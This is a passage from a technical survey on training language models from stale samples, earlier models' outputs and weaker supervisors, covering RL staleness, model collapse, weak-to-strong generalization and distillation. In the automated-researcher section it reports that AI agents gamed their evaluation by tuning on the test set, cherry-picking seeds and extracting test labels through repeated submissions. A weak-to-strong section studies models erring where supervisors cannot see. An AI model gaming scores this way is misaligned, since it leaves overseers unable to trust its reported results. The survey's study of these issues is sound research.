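| Xu and colleagues | 16 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | about 256 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0 to 1,023 | 4.0 | Not tested | 9.1 |

Larger models did not consistently lose less. In two of the three studies, the 8B model lost more than the 1.7B model. Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, which lost 4.6 points, more than their smallest model. Dividing each loss by the model's score with fresh samples also shows no trend. The comparisons leave out the scores before training, so they cannot show what share of its gain each model lost.

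Age alone doesn't predict the harm well, since samples 16 updates old did about as much harm in one study as far older samples did in the others. The learning rate, batch size and training data could all contribute. Zheng and colleagues and Tian and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so if a model collapsed late, the reported result would still be its earlier peak.

Bai and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, from 1.7B to 32B, and synchronized every 64 updates. They compared GRPO with two losses that leave out its clipping. One used the raw importance ratios, and the other, CISPO, capped each token's weight but never removed a token from the update. Both losses collapsed at 8B and 32B, but only CISPO collapsed at 1.7B, so the larger models were, if anything, more fragile here.

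That may be because all four models trained at the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶. Too high a rate may make large models fail first, as in O'Neill and colleagues' SFT runs. A version of GRPO that clips against a different copy of the model from the one that generated the samples did not collapse at any size, even though the product of the interval and the learning rate was 20 times the level at which Song and colleagues' runs failed.

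### Which stale updates do the harm

Zheng and colleagues removed clipping from the loss function to test whether a model could still learn the right things from stale samples. With samples 256 updates old, the model at first learned much faster than with clipping, sometimes as fast as with fresh samples, and then collapsed. The old samples evidently contained most of the information the model needed, but clipping had kept the model from using it.

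They then examined 90 million training tokens and found that the tokens with ratios furthest from 1 tended to be those the model was most uncertain about. Clipping often removed words such as "thus", "verify" and "simplify", which begin or connect steps of reasoning. These resemble the words on which Ren and colleagues' 14B student had its largest advantage over the 1.7B one. When samples are stale, clipping may therefore block learning at the decisions that matter most.

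M2PO, the proposed remedy, limits the average squared logarithm of the ratios across a batch to 0.04 and drops only the most extreme tokens until the batch meets that limit. If every ratio in a batch were 1.21, the average would be 0.036 and M2PO would drop nothing, whereas ordinary clipping would block every token that came from a good answer. In the 32B model, ordinary clipping removed 1.22% of tokens and M2PO removed 0.06%. Ordinary clipping removed only 0.66% in the 1.7B model, so the larger model's probabilities had not stayed closer to those of its old samples, though the two models come from different families.

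Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to a more specific cause. They let ratios range from 0 to 5, and training again went well before it collapsed. The warning sign was a token in a below-average answer whose ratio had fallen below a threshold such as 0.0001, by which point the model had learned almost never to write that token.

Ignoring the rest of the answer after those tokens prevented the collapse, while ignoring only the tokens themselves did not. Suppose an old, wrong answer begins by dividing by zero, and the model has since learned not to do that. The remaining steps follow from a beginning it would no longer write, but their own ratios can still look normal. Training therefore continues to make those steps less likely, which changes the model's behavior in situations it never reaches. Imitation theory describes much the same mismatch between the situations a model is trained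 on and the ones it reaches.

The researchers therefore discard the whole of any below-average answer that contains such a token. With samples up to 1,023 updates old, this method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and cut total training time by about a third. On the fifth model, Qwen3-8B, it scored 48.2%, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. Samples written entirely by the starting model were still useful. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on one set of answers for all 4,096 updates gave 45.7%, while refreshing the answers three times during training gave 48.0%.

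Xu and colleagues also found that when samples were stale, successive updates began to point the same way, so the model could overshoot. With fresh samples, each update was nearly unrelated in direction to the one before. In a 1.7B model trained on samples 16 updates old, the updates began to align around step 80, before the collapse around step 150. Their method, GAC, shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one and skips the update if the two are too similar.

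However, alignment is not a reliable warning sign of collapse. Song and colleagues observed runs near their stability limit in which alignment stayed low until shortly before they collapsed.

Each of the three teams used its own remedy to bring training on stale samples to within about two points of fresh GRPO, or above it, at every model size tested. The remedies may not carry over to other setups. M2PO left Qwen3 models 4 to 5 points below fresh GRPO when Xu and colleagues tried it on samples only 16 updates old, but Tian and colleagues used it with samples up to 1,023 updates old and got within 1.4 points of fresh GRPO or better. Still, changing the loss usually recovered several points, while changing the model size had no consistent effect.

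### Why the experiments disagree

The loss function is the most likely reason that Noukhovitch and colleagues found an effect of model size and the later studies did not. They tested size with online DPO, the method that was most tolerant of older samples among those they tried. Tang and colleagues also trained on pairs of responses. The studies with no clear effect of size all used GRPO or something similar, in which clipping and extreme ratios create problems that a larger model does not obviously solve.

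The task could also matter. Summaries are short, and a reward model can grade any of them as somewhat better or worse, whereas an answer to a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens and be marked only right or wrong. A long old sample is more likely to contain a step that the current model would never take, which makes everything after that step suspect.

The range of sizes is a weaker explanation. Noukhovitch and colleagues' models differed in size by a factor of seven and Song and colleagues' Llama models by a factor of three, so Song and colleagues were less likely to see a gradual trend. But Bai and colleagues tested models that differed by a factor of 19 and saw no gain in stability with size. Any effect of size might be limited to very small models, since the model that struggled most in the summarization test had only 410 million parameters.

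The studies also measured different things. A larger model could learn more from each stale sample and still collapse at the same learning rate, so both results could be right. Training the same models with online DPO and GRPO on the same task, with a separately tuned learning rate for each, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the loss.

### Slower training or a lower ceiling

A penalty that only slows training matters less than one that limits how good the model can become. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. They fitted each run's success rate *R* on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

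$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *C* is the computation used so far, and *A* is the ceiling (not the advantage from the clipping formula). *C*mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and *B* is 1, it reaches 40% at *C*mid, 50% at three times *C*mid and 56% at nine times.

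One study compared two ways of training a model on its own slightly old samples. In one, the model wrote a large batch and took several updates on it. In the other, the model kept writing during training and received new parameters after every update, even in the middle of an answer. The two methods had similar performance ceilings, but continuous generation reached its ceiling with much less computation. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best.

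Changing the loss, by contrast, raised the ceiling considerably, and computing the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, so even a brand-new sample is a little off-policy. Khatri and colleagues made these comparisons with an 8B model, so the results do not show whether the best lag grows with model size.

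Hu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, for 100 steps under two limits on how stale its samples could be. Under both limits, reward closely tracked that of synchronous training, but it rose somewhat more slowly under the looser one.

Age may not be the only reason for the slower progress. In that system, if the model updates while an answer is unfinished, the old version completes the answer, which then joins a later batch. The oldest samples are therefore the longest, and long answers probably come from harder problems. A batch with many old samples could yield less reward because its problems are harder, even if age does no harm. Comparing old and new answers to the same problems would separate the effect of age from that of difficulty.

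Hu and colleagues also used the system on a model of about 500 billion parameters and detected no loss of quality. Large models can clearly learn from mildly stale samples, but without a small model trained the same way, this result does not show that they do so better than small models.

### Learning from earlier generations

Staleness can also span generations of models, when a new model trains on text that its predecessors wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) fine-tuned a chain of language models with 125 million parameters, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly distorted text. This is called model collapse, and it differs from the sudden failures in RL. Nobody grades the text, so nothing corrects the errors that each generation passes on. Keeping a tenth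 of the original human text in the training data made the damage much milder.

A simple calculation shows why real data help so much. Suppose each generation estimates an average from *T* samples drawn from the previous generation's estimate, and the samples have variance σ². Every generation adds a new error with variance σ²/*T*, so after *n* generations the total is *n*σ²/*T*. Now suppose that each generation keeps all the earlier data, including the original, and adds *T* new samples. The samples added in generation *k* make up only 1/*k* of the data, so their error contributes σ²/(*Tk*²), and the total is

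$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

After 100 generations, the error variance is 100 times its original value if each generation's samples replace the earlier data, and about 1.6 times if they are added to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the equivalent result for linear regression and found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. They argue that accumulation is also the more realistic assumption, since older web data remains online when new models are released.

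Errors from synthetic data can persist even when they are bounded. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when synthetic text makes up a fixed share of a growing dataset. In their theory, even one synthetic example in a thousand can eventually stop further data from improving the model, because the synthetic examples contain a systematic error that adding more of the same mixture does not remove.

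In their simplified networks, synthetic data often harmed larger models more, because larger models fitted its errors more closely. Once a model had more than enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, extra size could instead reduce the damage, though not eliminate it. For very large datasets, it can take an extremely large model to reach that point, so greater size may well make a language model more vulnerable to earlier models' mistakes.

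## Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained strong models on weak models' labels and found that the strong model almost always did better than the weak one. If larger models fit earlier models' mistakes more closely, the strong model should have ended up little better. They used the weak model as a stand-in for people because they wanted to know how people could train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge.

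### How the experiment works

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

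$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had no chat training. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

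### Different trends on different tasks

On language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap, as did students with larger supervisors. Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer to a science question is correct. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.

In chess, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student grew. The model read the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Some students trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. The pretraining data had included only games by fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher), so a large model could already find good moves that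 its supervisor could not.

In chess, training through two intermediate model sizes raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students. The supervisor's labels were used to train a slightly larger model, which then labeled new puzzles for the next size up, and so on. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks.

The third task was reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. It is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. Training the student first on the conversation text, without the preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

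### Letting the student disagree

The biggest improvement on language tasks came from a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own current answer into the training target:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{supervisor's label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own answer}$$

The supervisor's label is a probability, while the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student gives it a high probability, which rounds to 1, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so training keeps the student close to its own answer instead of pulling it down towards 30%.

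With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for the smaller students. The rounding threshold also helps because it forces half of the student's answers in each batch to be "yes". This works only because the researchers balanced the datasets, and it would be hard to apply to open-ended text.

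### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. On all three kinds of task, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have repeated its wrong answers on at least 10% of questions, or at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

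Students copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling. But finding that moment requires true labels, which a developer relying on a weaker supervisor would not have. Oliveira and Paquette's theory predicts the same rise and fall, because a very wide student reproduces its teacher if training never stops. They also show that different parts of a task can need different stopping times, so there may be no single good stopping time.

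Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This is the opposite of what one would expect from strong model collapse. Burns and colleagues think that another model's errors are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

They checked this by varying how easy the errors were to learn. In one test, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt ("I think this is correct" or "incorrect"), so that the student could repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it. In another test, they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones. A simple classifier trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

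So the number of errors matters less than how easily the student can predict them. This fits the misfit inequality, in which a student gains by disagreeing with its teacher. The benefit of size could therefore disappear if a large model can easily predict its supervisor's mistakes.

### Newer models and unfamiliar data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment with open models. They also made it harder by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. In these tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised students of two sizes on each task:

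| Task and student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Product reviews, Qwen2.5-14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% |
| Medical exams, Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 18% |
| Medical exams, Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 18% |

The larger student was more accurate on both tasks, but its PGR was higher only on the reviews. The result for Meditron-7B is very uncertain because its ceiling was only 1.9 points above the supervisor's accuracy. An error of 0.2 points in the student's accuracy would change its PGR by about 10 points.

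Supervisors were less useful on unfamiliar data. For reviews by people whose writing the supervisor had not trained on, PGR fell from 53% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 31% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop was larger in image recognition, where AlexNet, an old network, supervised a much better one. PGR was 61% on ordinary photographs, 4% on wildlife pictures from new cameras and 2% on tissue scans from new hospitals. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of artificial corruption that the researchers applied to the photographs.

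The confidence loss did not help much either, giving a lower PGR than ordinary training in six of the seven tests with language models. This may be partly because most of the students in these tests were much closer in size to their supervisors than the student was in the pair for which Burns and colleagues reported the jump to 80%.

Jeon and colleagues had more success with several supervisors at once. Their method, RAVEN, starts with examples that all the supervisors agree on, then adjusts the weight given to each supervisor's labels. With three supervisors, Qwen2.5-7B's PGR on unfamiliar reviews rose from 30% to 86%. In the image tests, RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no true labels to check the supervisors against.

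*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on preferences improved more when their supervisor was closer to them in size. It also reports that a 7B student with a 3B supervisor improved more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor. The supervisors differed in size too, so this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of student size.

### Mistakes the supervisor cannot see

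A student can have a good average score and still make most of its mistakes where its supervisor would not detect them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

They had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless replies, while another training goal pulled the other way. In one version, the student received an extra reward whenever it preferred a harmful reply. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful replies, since being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless. The researchers then found the cases that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one does not:

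$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{new mistakes on cases only the strong model knows}}{\text{all new mistakes}}$$

A model counts as knowing a case if its confidence in the right answer is at least 75%. The score is the percentage of new mistakes caused by the conflict that are on cases only the strong model knows. Ideally the score would be low, because if the strong model has to make new mistakes, they should start with the cases it is unsure about.

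Yang and colleagues used models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B and found such mistakes in almost every experiment. The score rose with the gap in ability between student and supervisor. Training through an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat.

This is a reason to worry about large gaps, but part of the trend may follow from the definition. A stronger student knows more cases that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its mistakes would be in those cases even if the conflict affected all cases equally. Comparing the score with the share of all cases that only the student knows would correct for this. The word "deception" also suggests intent, which the score does not measure. In the reward modeling tests, the student only chose between two replies, and the score recorded which kinds of cases it got wrong.

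*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a student might also pick up misalignment from its supervisor, but does not test this for lack of suitable data.

### AI agents search for better methods

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B supervising Qwen3-4B. Their best PGR was 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. They reached a PGR of 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

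Several of their methods used what the student already knew to decide which labels to trust:

- One method, with a PGR of 78%, asked the untrained student for its own preference in several ways. It then estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong and corrected the labels accordingly.
- Another, with a PGR of 75%, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the text, for instance because similar examples had the same label. This is close to Lang and colleagues' theory, in which correctly labeled neighbors help a student overcome its teacher's errors.

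The 97% probably overstates how well the methods would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out the true labels of individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

Tests on other data are more informative. The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics and code. A second method worked for mathematics but failed on code, where the untrained student's own judgments were much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's preferences was too crude. The results show that a 4B student can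 recover much more from weak labels than it does with ordinary training, but they don't show that a larger student would recover even more.

### Whether the student learns anything new

One objection is that the student has already learned the task. The labels would then only indicate which task to do, and a larger student would do better because it had learned more before seeing them.

Burns and colleagues largely accept this and rely on it. In their view, a weak supervisor only needs to bring out abilities the strong model already has, not teach it new ones. Some of their results support this view. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. When the five labels came from a weak supervisor instead, the largest models did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels,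 or better.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of Pythia and OLMo models saved at different stages of pretraining. The models outperformed their supervisors only after enough pretraining. A model's parameter count doesn't change during pretraining, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

Yao and colleagues also explain this with a mathematical model. In it, a student with random starting parameters can't learn the task even from true labels. If pretraining has already brought the student close enough to the right direction, weak labels move it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. They proved this only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network, but in simulations a start up to about 50 degrees away could be enough.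 The student needs pretraining partly because they chose a kind of task that is very hard to learn from scratch. In Wu and colleagues' theory, students can outperform their supervisors without pretraining.

The weak labels still do more than identify the task. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on them made the right answers easier to read from its internal activations. The researchers first trained a linear classifier on a frozen model's activations, using true labels, and it was right 72% of the time on average. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels beforehand, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels.

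Whether this counts as learning depends on what the student already knew, which researchers can partly measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier on one set of questions to predict which questions a strong model could already answer. The classifier also worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels. Reporting PGR separately for questions the student could and could not already answer would show how much of the gain was newly learned.

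Whether training creates an ability or brings out an existing one may not matter much to a developer, since the ability is equally useful either way. It matters more for explaining why larger students do better. If labels mainly bring out existing knowledge, larger students do better because they learned more in pretraining, not because they learn more from each label.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

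Burns and colleagues discuss two differences between a small language model and a human supervisor that could make these results too optimistic. Large models learn from human text, so they may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes, but they have had much less training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Almost all the benefit disappeared in the test that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

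The second difference is that the pretraining data contained good human answers to many of the test tasks. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of abilities beyond any person's, so those abilities might be harder to bring out.

An image experiment partly addresses the second concern. It used labels from AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of test images correctly, to train classifiers built on two versions of DINO, a vision model pretrained without class labels. These classifiers reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy. A strong model can therefore outperform its supervisor on a task that its pretraining data did not demonstrate, at least when pretraining has taught it to tell the objects apart.

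Nobody has answered the first concern as directly. Larger students copied fewer errors, which is encouraging, but that finding comes from the setup in question. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise today's strongest models, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones.

### What a rising PGR says about size

When PGR rises with student size and the supervisor stays the same, larger students get a larger share of the benefit that true labels would have given them. PGR rose this way on the 22 language tasks and on Jeon and colleagues' product reviews, but not in chess or reward modeling.

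A rising PGR doesn't mean that larger students learn more from the labels, because the formula leaves out what they could do beforehand. Here is an invented example with a supervisor that scores 60%:

| | Score before training | Score after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small student | 55% | 66% | 70% | 60% | 11 points |
| Large student | 76% | 78% | 80% | 90% | 2 points |

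PGR rises from 60% to 90%, but the large student has learned much less from the labels.

PGR can also fall while students do better. In the DINO experiment, the weaker student gained 4.1 points over AlexNet, out of a possible 7.1, for a PGR of 58%. The stronger student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, for a PGR of 42%. Because accuracy and PGR rank the two students differently, a study of size should report the scores before training, after training and at the ceiling, as well as PGR.

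PGR also doesn't measure the self-other gap, because neither set of labels comes from the student. The confidence loss comes closest to measuring it, since it adds the student's own current answers to the supervisor's labels. Those answers helped the largest students a lot and slightly harmed the small ones. Size therefore seems to have made the students' own answers more useful, which would widen the self-other gap as models grow.

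However, Burns and colleagues set the maximum α at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the largest students' training also gave more weight to their own answers. Training students of every size once on the supervisor's labels alone and once on their own answers alone would remove this confound.

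## Strong models trained on text that weaker models wrote

A label gives the student one answer per question, while a written solution also includes steps and has a particular length and layout. SFT makes the student more likely to reproduce the answer and all of these features, so a strong student can pick up a weaker model's habits and mistakes from its text.

The wording of the reasoning can matter more than the answers. In a test in *TraceForge* (2026), two training sets had the same answers from a strong teacher, but different systems wrote the reasoning. Training on one set led to scores of 59% and 60% on two programming benchmarks, while training on the other led to 4% and 7%. This fits the explanation that students lose skill when they adopt a style of reasoning they are bad at using. In *CROCO*, supervised fine-tuning on a 3B model's best answers also lowered a 9B student's scores.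 But several experiments have found ways for strong students to gain from weaker models.

### Small teachers in pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, crossed four sizes of teacher with four sizes of student. They pretrained models of 0.7B, 1.7B, 3.8B and 8B parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without a teacher. The teachers wrote nothing. They gave probabilities for every next token in text from the web, which is much more information than a label but less than a whole output. The student minimized a mixture of two losses:

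$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{loss on the real next token} + \alpha \times \text{distance from the teacher's probabilities}$$

Suppose α is 0.2 and the teacher gives the real next token a 30% chance. The student's target for that token is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%, and the other 14% goes to the teacher's alternatives.

Lu and Liu measured perplexity, where 12 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They did this on unseen text from the training source and on 11 other collections, including code, mathematics, news and law. They also averaged accuracy over 15 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage improvement over the same student without a teacher, at the best α for each measure:

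| Student | Teacher | Perplexity, familiar text | Perplexity, unfamiliar text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.7B | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 1.7B | 1.7B | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 3.8B | 0.7B | −1.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3.8B | 1.7B | −0.3 | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| 3.8B | 3.8B | +1.2 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| 8B | 0.7B | −3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| 8B | 1.7B | −1.9 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| 8B | 3.8B | −0.6 | +4.8 | +1.8 |
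| 8B | 8B | +0.8 | +7.1 | +3.1 |

Every smaller teacher made the 8B student worse on familiar text and better on unfamiliar text. The benchmark gains are small. A relative gain of 1.8% on the 8B student's baseline accuracy of 43.5% is less than one percentage point. Choosing the best of six values of α separately for each measure may also have inflated the gains. On familiar text, the best α for the 8B student with a smaller teacher was always 0.2, the lowest value tested, so a lower value might have done less harm.

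The two perplexity measures probably diverge because the student trains on billions of real tokens from the familiar source. A large student can learn to predict that text better than a small teacher does, in which case the teacher's probabilities pull it towards worse predictions. On unfamiliar text, the student's predictions are more often uncertain, and even a weak teacher's ranking of possible next tokens can help.

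A token-by-token analysis of 1.7B-parameter students supports this. Lu and Liu checked whether the actual next token was among the top ten predictions of the teacher and of a baseline student trained without a teacher. Distillation improved perplexity by 30 to 40% on tokens that were only in the teacher's top ten, and by about 10% on tokens that were in neither model's. It made perplexity 55 to 65% worse on tokens that were only in the baseline student's top ten. Most of the benefit was on tokens that were hard for the baseline student to predict.

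When the 0.7B model taught the 1.7B one, two collections of code and one of mathematics accounted for nearly four-fifths of the average gain on unfamiliar text, while results on Wikipedia and general web text barely changed. The token analysis covered only web text and Wikipedia, so it does not explain why results on code improved so much.

These results also allow a rough check on the self-other gap. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on the same amount of text with a different random seed, is the nearest thing here to the student itself. The question is how much more a student gains from this twin than from a smaller teacher:

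| Extra gain from a same-size teacher, unfamiliar text | 1.7B student | 3.8B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the 0.7B teacher | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Compared with the next size down | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The gap triples as the student grows if the same small teacher is used throughout, but hardly changes if the teacher is always a little under half the student's size. With these scaled teachers, the gap also hardly changes on familiar text (1.3, 1.5 and 1.4). So the widening in the first row seems to come from the teacher getting smaller relative to the student, and there is little sign that larger students are better or worse at learning from other models.

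These results all depend on keeping the real text in the mixture. When the 1.7B student trained only on the 0.7B teacher's probabilities, perplexity got 22% worse on familiar text and 28% worse on unfamiliar text.

### More solutions for the same computation

Weaker models also take less compute to run, so a developer can collect more text from them. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared Gemma2-9B's and Gemma2-27B's solutions to math problems. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so three solutions from the 9B model take as much compute as one from the 27B model. The researchers discarded solutions with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned student models on the rest.

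With the compute needed to generate one 27B solution per problem, the 9B model solved 11% more of the problems than the 27B model and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. However, in a sample the researchers read themselves, solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were 7% more common from the 9B model.

Students did better with the cheaper text anyway. The table gives the relative gain on the MATH benchmark from using the 9B model's solutions instead of the 27B model's, so a gain of 5% would turn a score of 40% into 42%:

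| Student | 3 solutions against 1 | 30 solutions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B (9B text is its own) | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B (27B text is its own) | 5.8% | 4.3% |

All three students learned more from the 9B model's text than from the 27B model's. That text was the 9B student's own but not the 27B student's, so the results don't show that larger models are better at learning from other models' text. When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each model, the 27B model's text worked better. The 9B model's advantage had come from supplying more solutions, and both the wider range of problems and the variety of solutions contributed.

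The 9B model's text contained faulty reasoning, but students trained on it used faulty reasoning no more often than the other students, as judged by a Gemini model.

The filter was more important. Without it, more than 65% of both models' solutions had wrong answers, and the 27B model's text became slightly better for training. Having a language model check the answers cut the share of wrong ones to about 25%, but the 27B model's text was still slightly better. So for these two models, the smaller model's text was better only when the right answers were known.

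A larger price difference changed this. At 2024 prices, one solution from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost as much as 35 from the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training on Flash's text worked better for all three students, with or without filtering. With filtering, the relative gain was 31.6% for the 7B student, 14.4% for the 9B student and 10.9% for the 27B student. Larger students may have gained less because they need fewer examples, though their scores also had less room to rise. Without filtering, the 7B and 9B students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained so many wrong solutions.

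### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

SFT on a weaker model's text makes the student more like that model. Preference training can avoid this by using the weak text only as one side of a comparison. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own.

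Geng and colleagues first took a public set of paired answers and removed every pair involving a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. They trained two students on what was left, using either SFT on the better answer or DPO on the pair:

| Average over eight benchmarks | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the better answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
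| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The larger student lost about twice as much from SFT and gained half as much from DPO. Both students trained on the same text, but it was further below the larger student's level, so size and relative strength again changed together.

A simpler test shows that training on the difference between two answers can push a student past both. Llama-3.2-3B used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two taught it to use more headings but not when to stop, and it then used 81, turning almost every word into a heading. After DPO with the preference reversed, it used 1.1.

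The method also worked at a practical scale. Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot, had been trained on answers from models of up to 72B parameters, and GPT-4o chose the better answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues retrained its 8B starting model to prefer answers by Qwen2.5-3B to answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, without using a model to judge them. The 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model scored 57.5. Training the 8B model to prefer a 1.5B model's answers to a 0.5B model's raised its average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored only 45.8.

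Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger quality gap between the two models helped the student until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which widening it made no further difference. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the student to avoid the smaller models' answers, which were still much better than its own.

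They also proved a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let *s*, *c* and *r* be how closely the parameters of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher point in the true direction, where 1 is perfect. With enough parameters and the right amount of training, the student is very likely to improve if

$$(c-r)(1-s^2) - s \times \text{overlap} > 0$$

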